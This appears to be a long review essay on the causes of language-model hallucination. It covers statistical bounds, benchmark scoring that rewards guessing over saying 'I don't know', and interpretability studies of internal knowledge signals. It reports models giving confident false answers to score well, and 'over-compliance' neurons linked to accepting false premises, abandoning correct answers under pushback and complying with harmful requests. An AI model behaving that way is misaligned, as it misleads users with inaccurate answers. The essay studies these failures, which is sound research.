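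They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. If she crosses out one record at random, there is a 20 percent chance that its species appears nowhere else in her notes. So 20 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next bird she sees will belong to a new species. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how often a new sentence will state a fact that the text doesn't contain.

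Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated base model must hallucinate on arbitrary facts at close to this rate. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears once, about half of the model's lunch posts will be false. Their theorem assumes that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others. It also describes a model that writes unprompted and never says "I don't know".

The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues includes both. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. For facts that follow no pattern, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

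err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20 percent of them are singletons, and δ is zero. The third term is then about 0.015, and the model's error rate must be at least 18 percent. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum error rate falls to 8 percent. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as "at least 20%", which is close enough for a very large collection. They also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of roughly the singleton rate, so singletons don't force the error rate much higher.

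Singletons, the birthdays that appeared once, matter because they indicate how many birthdays the model has never seen. The model may have memorised the singletons themselves, so the errors need not fall on them. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, so someone who asks mostly about rarely mentioned people, such as her neighbours, will see more errors.

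Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. The theorem also fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since almost every capital appears many times in the training data.

But this statistical argument does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. In one case that Kalai and Vempala mention, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented legal cases. Chatbots are also notorious for inventing academic papers. Most real papers appear repeatedly in the training text, on their authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' references. The singleton rate for papers should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that it is not statistically necessary for models to invent them. They suggest that a model may lack the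 capacity to store so many titles, and that looking them up in a database would then help. They also see no statistical reason for a summary to contradict the document it summarises, because a program could check the summary against the document and discard it if the two conflict.

### Errors from poor models

The Is-It-Valid bound holds whatever causes the mislabelling, so Kalai and colleagues can also apply it to errors unrelated to rare facts. A model may be unable to represent a pattern even when the training text is full of examples. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two openings are equally common, it must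 be wrong at least half the time.

DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern equivalent. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably counts one D. They assume that the two models had similar training data, and infer that V3 failed because it was a poor model for the task. More reasoning can fix an error like this, but it can't reveal a birthday that the model has never seen.

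*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also briefly lists other causes. Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, and they make mistakes on questions unlike any in it, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. Some questions, such as a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message, would take any computer too long to answer.

### A reply to the argument from intention

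People who think models err because they lack intentions often point out that a model only predicts the next word. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues reply that, statistically, this matters no more than the fact that "any human speaker produces one word at a time". Their proof uses only the probabilities of complete sentences, so it would also apply to a system that produced each sentence all at once. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language.

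They make this claim "ignoring computation", which is an important qualification because a real model has limited time to work out each word and may produce an opening that it can't finish truthfully. Kalai and Vempala similarly concede that although an author can output a book one word at a time, writing it takes many drafts.

The reply refutes the claim that word-by-word output causes hallucinations by itself, but not the claim that nothing in the process checks a sentence against the world. The statistical account relies on a similar claim, because a model fitted to the distribution of language reproduces what people tend to write, whether or not it has grounds for a particular date. But the account can also predict which facts a model is likely to get wrong, from how often they appear in the training text.

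### Why guessing survives later training

The bound covers calibrated models, so it implies little about a chatbot that has been through further training. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Developers can also train a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues look at how developers test their models to explain why hallucinations persist anyway.

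Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. This is also true of a chatbot that can search the web, because when its search finds nothing, guessing still has a better expected score than saying "I don't know".

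Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests from four leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common such marking is. They included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten use right-or-wrong marking and give no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, another language model marks answers to real users' requests out of ten. It is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than a partly invented answer.

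Ten tests are a small sample, though Kalai and colleagues chose them because developers take notice of them. Abstention also matters more on some tests than on others, because some answers are easier to check. A user can run a software fix to see whether it works but may have no way to check a date.

The survey shows how developers measure models, but not how they train them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores, so the marking shapes the models even if nobody trains directly on the tests. That is plausible, but they didn't train two models under different marking schemes and compare the results. They also write, in a post on OpenAI's website, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The incentive also better explains why models answer than why they sound so sure. "Probably 15 June" is as likely to be right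 as "15 June", and would earn the same point from any marker who accepted it.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Teachers have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. The American SAT once did so, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Suppose an examiner wants students to answer only when they are more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A student with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

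p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A student who is 80 percent sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one who is 70 percent sure expects to lose 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. With no threshold, the penalty is zero, as in ordinary right-or-wrong marking. The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67 percent confidence; the figure is correct in the *Nature* version.

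Some earlier hallucination tests penalized wrong answers, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise the question doesn't indicate how cautious the answer should be, and whether a cautious model outscores a bolder one depends on the marking scheme. They also propose that developers add open rubrics to the tests developers already care about, because specialized hallucination tests rarely reach the main leaderboards.

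They tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Each of four models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

| | Right, no check | Right, with check | Right minus wrong, no check | Right minus wrong, with check |
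|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy because some of the answers it removed were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's error rate, for example, fell from about 44 to about 14 percent. When a wrong answer loses a point, as in the last two columns, the check improves every model's score.

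The models in the table were not told how their answers would be marked. When Kalai and colleagues told them, the check improved the scores at every penalty above zero that they tried. Scores also improved at a penalty of zero, but there they replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Stating the penalty alone didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

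A practical objection, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could learn to obey a stated threshold in tests and still guess whenever nobody states one.

### Two models and one test

The clearest illustration of the marking problem is a comparison of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues first published it in 2025, using figures from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. For the *Nature* version, they repeated the test and added a run in which they told both models to make their best guess.

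| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model in both ordinary runs, but it gives about three times as many wrong answers in the first run and almost four times as many in the second.

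The final run helps explain the gap. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything, and its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent, close to that of o4-mini. The two models therefore seem to have about the same knowledge and differ mainly in when they answer. GPT-5-mini answered about another 62 percent of the questions, which raised its share of right answers by 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so there was good reason to withhold them.

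GPT-5-mini is still far from reliable. In the ordinary rerun, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The model was not told of any penalty for errors, but with a penalty of one point per error it would have scored below zero.

The comparison also counts against the strongest reading of the incentive argument. Accuracy scores may discourage developers from releasing models that abstain, but they didn't stop OpenAI from releasing one that abstains on more than half of these questions and is slightly less accurate than an older model.

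### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala caution in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the title does not mean every language model must hallucinate, since later training can reduce hallucinations but make the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues add a simple counterexample, a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer whatever they cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would answer too few questions for most people to want it as their only assistant.

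Other researchers do claim that hallucinations are inevitable, based on the theory of what computers can compute. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates and strengthens a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. The proof depends on the fact that every language model is a computer program, and that all possible programs can be put in a numbered list.

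The argument constructs a set of correct answers that no program on the list can match. The correct answer to question 1 can be anything except program 1's answer. The correct answer to question 2 can be anything except the answers of programs 1 and 2, and so on. There are infinitely many possible answers, so some always remain to count as correct. Program 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every question after it. Every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onwards, so every possible language model is wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data.

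This reasoning is valid, but it shows only that there is some set of correct answers on which every model would fail. It doesn't show that the answers to real questions form such a set. It also conflicts with the usual definition of hallucination, because it must sometimes count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If abstaining were always acceptable, a program that always abstained would never fail, and the proof would not hold.

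Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but object to what people infer from it. Infinitely many questions can make up a tiny share of what users ask. For example, if someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the first head could come on any of infinitely many tosses after the 20th, but the chance that it comes that late is less than one in a million. They prove that for any set of correct answers and any pattern of user questions, enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes.

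The algorithm in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorises questions and their answers, and returns a blank for any question it hasn't stored. With enough examples, it will have stored nearly everything that users are likely to ask. But the number required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters using 26 letters and a space, and the guarantee requires more examples than that. They acknowledge that the number can be huge, and don't recommend the algorithm for practical use. They aim to show that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not a limit on what computers can compute.

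That conclusion is compatible with the singleton result. Kalai and Vempala's paper assumes that the training data do not differ from the real world, although Suzuki and colleagues describe it as being about data that do. The results differ because Suzuki and colleagues let the training data grow without limit, whereas Kalai and Vempala consider a model trained on a fixed amount. In practice, more data may not help quickly. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of the people or things mentioned appear only once, however large the collection becomes.

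A separate line of theory concerns how often errors must occur. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a collection that the player knows. In each round the opponent reveals one string from the language, and the player must produce a string from the same language that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that if the languages in the collection can be put in a numbered list, some algorithm will make only finitely many errors.

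Panigrahi and colleagues study collections too large for any such list, and let the player go on making errors at a limited rate. They find that for every rate above zero, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest long-run error rate any algorithm can achieve. The lowest achievable rate is 10 percent for one collection, for example, and 50 percent for another. For yet another collection, the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

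These rates don't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong, because the game has no questions or facts about the world and does not let the player abstain. The game is useful because it shows that errors can be "inevitable" whether they make up a share of outputs that shrinks toward zero or all of them. A proof that some errors must occur therefore doesn't settle the more useful question of how often they occur.

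For questions about the real world, the dispute is about abstention. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked the answer would avoid both the singleton bound and the list of programs, provided that abstaining is acceptable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language. A model that knows some Māori has a harder task, because it must determine which of its answers are likely to be correct.

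## The view that models carry signs of what they know but do not always speak from them

A model that hasn't learned Adam Kalai's birthday could avoid a false answer by declining, but only if something inside it differs between a question about his birthday and one about Einstein's. Several research groups have found such differences by measuring a model's internal activity as it processes a question, and can often predict from this activity whether its answer will be right. Activity that allows such a prediction is a knowledge signal. On this view, many hallucinations occur because a model's output doesn't follow its knowledge signal.

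A model can fail to answer from what it knows in two ways. It may lack a fact and carry a sign that it does, but guess anyway when it should abstain or look the fact up. Or it may give the right answer to a plain question, but a wrong one when something in the prompt misleads it, even though it could have answered correctly.

### Reading a model's activity

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Many activations come from neurons, small units that each compute one number and add something to the layer's output. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total.

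A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on questions with known answers, label each response right or wrong, and fit weights that separate the two groups. They test the probe on new questions. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe assigns a higher risk of error to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

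In the earliest work, from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to estimate the probability that their answers were true, and large models did this fairly well when the question had a suitable format. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues reported that the internal signal of truthfulness is strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as the date in a sentence about a birthday.

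A probe shows only that certain activations are correlated with correct answers. The model might compute these activations without using them to produce its answer. To find out whether they affect the output, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model writes, as several groups have done.

### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for activity in a model that distinguishes names it can recall facts about from names it can't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and prompted two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

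Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to many unrelated things. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. Many of these patterns respond to something a person can name. The researchers scored each pattern by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. For example, a pattern active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown names would score 0.85.

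Some patterns scored well on all four kinds of name. One responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another responds to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The most general patterns are in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues found these patterns in the base model, then tested whether they also affect the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name pattern to its activations, it declined almost every time. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this pattern, it declined far less often. Adding the known-name pattern reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball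 player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they added the known-name pattern.

These results suggest that the base model already has an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, and that chat training links this signal to declining to answer. A base model that invents facts about Wilson Brown may therefore have the signal without having learned to abstain when a name is unfamiliar.

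The same patterns affect how the model recalls facts. Language models contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact about a famous player, certain heads carry it from the player's name to the position where the answer begins. These heads give less weight to unknown names, and they also give less weight to a famous name when the unknown-name pattern is added to it.

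Ferrando and colleagues added patterns about twice as large as the model's normal activations at that point, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding either pattern changed this tendency only slightly.

A model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for patterns in a chat model's activity, just before it begins an answer, that separate right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier Gemma model with about two billion parameters, the best pattern separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same pattern is active on passages about undisclosed or unknown matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

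This is direct evidence for the view, because the model gave wrong answers even though a sign of trouble was present before it started writing. But the sign is unreliable. At 0.73, about one comparison in four is wrong, so a developer who made the model decline whenever the pattern was strong would also lose many correct answers.

### A default towards declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. They approximated the model with a more readable one built from 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features activate or suppress others, then changed features in the original model to check their findings.

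They gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, so that it behaved like a base model. It continued with "Pickleball". Asked about Batkin's sport in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. This happens by default, whatever the question.
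2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that push.
3. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, features related to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The model declines to answer about Michael Batkin because nothing suppresses its default refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

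The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, an author of the Anthropic study. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt, but none were active for Batson. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. Lindsey and colleagues infer that recognising Karpathy's name switched off the default, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

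This helps explain invented references, for which Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason. If a familiar author is enough to switch off the default, a model will name a paper whether or not it can recall the right one.

The Anthropic mechanism, unlike the singleton argument, also implies that a chat model should guess more often about a well-known person's obscure facts than about an unknown person. Adam Kalai's birthday may be an example, because his name appears on many papers but his birthday probably doesn't. DeepSeek-V3's three invented dates fit this pattern, but Lindsey and colleagues examined only Claude.

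Some of Lindsey and colleagues' interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. Others worked only at strengths well above the features' natural levels. The researchers take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose to report successful cases, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

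Mechanisms of this kind probably exist, because two teams using different methods on different models reached results that agree. Their agreement doesn't establish how many hallucinations the mechanism causes, and Karpathy's paper traces only a single example.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict errors. They asked six open models trivia questions and sampled ten answers to each question. They kept 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. They measured each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's whole output, separately for the words that gave the answer and for the rest of the response.

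Gao and colleagues then trained a probe with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons whose activity still counted towards "hallucination" became the H-Neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model. For comparison, they also trained probes on equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers that each probe classified correctly on trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of an invented medicine. They balanced right and wrong answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

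| | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

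The H-Neurons predicted errors better than random neurons in every row but one. On invented things, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing. Even a handful of random neurons often predicts errors better than chance, so the signal is probably spread widely through the model.

To see what the H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. The trend was uneven, and in Gemma 3 4B the tendency to give in to objections first rose and then fell.

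Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. This fits the Anthropic finding, in which hallucination also results from a failure to decline. But some definitions of hallucination do not cover all four behaviours, since a model that follows a misleading passage is still faithful to its source.

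### Do base models have them?

Gao and colleagues also applied the probes trained on the instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models. The probes predicted errors better than chance in all six models and on all three sets of questions. On trivia, their AUROC was above 0.86 for both Mistral models. In most of the models, instruction training had also changed the H-Neurons less than it changed other neurons. The signal therefore exists before alignment training, as it did in Ferrando and colleagues' work.

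The researchers also attribute the neurons to next-token training. Finding the neurons in base models is consistent with this, but a neuron can predict errors without causing them. The experiment shows that the signal appears before alignment training, but not how much it contributes to the base model's errors.

### Repeating the search

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B predicted errors on trivia with an AUROC of 0.81. Eight neurons reached 0.97 on biomedical questions, and four reached 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

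They had less success in showing that these particular neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated in activity with neurons they had not selected. When they refitted the probe with a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices ranked near the top. A neuron selected from a correlated group can give a useful signal, but the others in the group would have done as well.

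The interventions had small effects. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, and doubling their activity lowered it to 49.0. Cavus and colleagues report that switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the drop, and they take this as confirmation that the H-Neurons affect behaviour. The drop is surprising, though, because switching off neurons that promote false answers should raise accuracy. The scoring rule may explain it. Refusals count as wrong, so replacing a wrong guess with "I don't know" would not change the model's score, while replacing a right one would lower it.

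Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether neurons that predict errors on one kind of task also predict them on others. They trained probes on six kinds of task in five small open models. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on, but only 0.563 on the other kinds. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature inside a model.

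However, their tasks vary widely, including trivia, judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgments and spotting security flaws in code. Mislabeling a piece of code is an error, but a very different one from inventing a birthday. The probes transfer better between sets of factual questions. Gao and colleagues' trivia probes classified 66 to 76 percent of biomedical answers correctly, and Cavus and colleagues found better-than-chance results in all six transfers they tried between their three question sets. A developer could reasonably hope to detect many factual errors this way, but would have to test the detector again for each new use.

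### When a common association wins

The work on names and neurons mostly concerns facts that a model lacks. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) studied errors on facts a model has. They sampled five answers to each question and treated the model as knowing the fact if at least four were right. They then added three other questions with wrong answers, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H, before the original question. If this lowered the right answer in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, they counted the case as a hallucination despite knowledge.

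That way of counting is generous, because the altered prompt labels its answers "wrong answer" and a model that adds another wrong answer is arguably following the pattern. The experiment shows that a prompt can stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise give reliably, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to push them towards the pattern found with right answers. Steering adds no new facts, so it helps little when the model lacks the fact. It could work better with numbers computed from the model's activations before the wrong answer rather than after it. Adding the numbers to the model's main stream of activations harmed its general ability to predict text, so they also tried intervening only where a probe detected a likely hallucination.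 They caution that a model made to rank the right answer above the wrong one won't necessarily write the right one.

Other researchers explain such errors by how often things occur together in the training text. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, a model hallucinates when frequent but false associations outweigh the faithful ones. The paper's tracing method randomly changes parts of the prompt and measures which of the unchanged parts keep producing the hallucination. The paper reports that the associations it identifies also have support in the model's training text.

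Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple example. A user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, but the car can't be washed if it stays at home. Their mathematical account treats the model as choosing between a shortcut, here the distance, and the cue that matters, here the car wash. Under their assumptions, roughly

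P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≥ (f_s / f_r) × (c_s / c_r)

Here f_s and f_r are the frequencies of the shortcut and the right association in the training text. c_s is the probability that the model gives the shortcut answer if it follows the shortcut, and c_r is the probability that it gives the right answer if it follows the right association. If the shortcut is nine times as frequent and c_s equals c_r, the wrong answer is at least about nine times as probable as the right one, even though the prompt contains everything needed to answer correctly.

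The result depends heavily on Hu and colleagues' assumption that once a prompt contains both cues, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weight. This comes close to assuming that the model ignores the evidence, which is the behaviour they want to explain. They defend the assumption for cues that rarely appeared together in the training text. If the cues often appeared together, the model may have learned which one matters, and the error may not occur.

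Their experiments are more informative. In one, they described a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They asked eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models 2,925 such questions, with web search turned off. When the two names were the only options, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent. The models made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

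The other experiment used 500 everyday choices that resemble the car wash question. DeepSeek chose wrongly 36.4 percent of the time, Claude 16.2, GPT 8.8 and Gemini 3.6. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to contain a trap, so these figures don't show how often the models err in general. Telling someone to walk to a car wash is bad advice, not a false statement about the world, and some researchers would call it a reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

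Hu and colleagues observed only the models' answers, not their internal activity. A model that answers the separate question correctly can retrieve the fact from that prompt, but it may not have retrieved it while choosing between the scientists. Their evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Ferrando and colleagues' measurements do. It still shows that missing knowledge alone does not explain many of the errors, which limits how much the singleton argument can explain.

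### Is it truth that the signals track?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods for detecting what a model believes, Azaria and Mitchell's probe and a method by Burns and colleagues. Both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

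A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. If the true sentences in a training set are also the ones that people write most often, a probe could separate them from the false ones by how common they are. It would score well on similar examples, but it would classify a widespread myth as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions behind existing probing methods and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

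Later experiments answer part of this criticism. Changing the known-name and unknown-name activity makes a model decline or guess, so the model does use it. But these experiments don't show that the activity represents truth. Recognising Michael Jordan's name is different from judging whether a sentence about him is true, and in the Karpathy case the model recognised the name but still gave a false answer. The H-Neurons may track a tendency to comply, and Vaddi and Vaddi found poor transfer between tasks, which counts against a general truth signal, at least in those neurons.

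A signal doesn't have to represent truth to prevent some hallucinations. If a model declined to answer whenever it failed to recognise a name, it would invent fewer facts about people it doesn't know. It would still repeat myths, because they are familiar, and it could still credit Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. Developers can use a familiarity signal without settling the philosophical dispute, provided they don't treat it as a test of whether an answer is true.

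*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues against this view. It claims that models hallucinate because they have no internal representation of propositions, the true or false claims that sentences express. "Paris is the capital of France" and "La capitale de la France est Paris" express the same proposition in different words. According to the preprint, a model represents meaning at the level of tokens, so truth and falsity cannot constrain what it writes.

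The preprint calls this the "truth representation problem" and separates it from the "truth source problem", in which neither training text nor user prompts are reliable sources of truth. For example, the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains appears in print much more often than the correction. Cleaning up the training text would help with the myth, but the preprint argues that this would not stop a model from inventing claims that appear nowhere in that text. The preprint regards such inventions as the typical hallucination.

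That distinction is useful, and Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming error-free training text. But their proof doesn't rely on any claim about propositions. A system that represented every birthday it had learned as a proposition would still have to guess or abstain when asked for one it hadn't learned. So a lack of such representations can't fully explain these errors.

The preprint also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that language models have nothing inside them corresponding to a proposition, only blends of things that tend to occur together. One of the Anthropic experiments is evidence against the idea that models only blend. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active before the model answered, and when they replaced these with features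 for California, it answered "Sacramento". In both cases, the model combined the state with the relation "capital of" to produce the right city. They also found a more direct association between Dallas and Austin that was active at the same time.

The experiment shows that a model can represent a relation in a structured way and use it to reach an answer. Neither it nor the experiments on names and neurons show that the model marks "Austin is the capital of Texas" as true, which the preprint says is missing. The name and neuron experiments do count against the stronger claim that nothing inside a model can steer it away from a falsehood, because the "can't answer" features in Haiku do this when it is asked about Michael Batkin.

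The failure of existing detectors doesn't prove that models can't represent truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reject that inference, and in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of their paper, they call recent arguments that language models can't have beliefs "misguided". Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the argument that a model can't represent the world because it was trained only to predict the next word.

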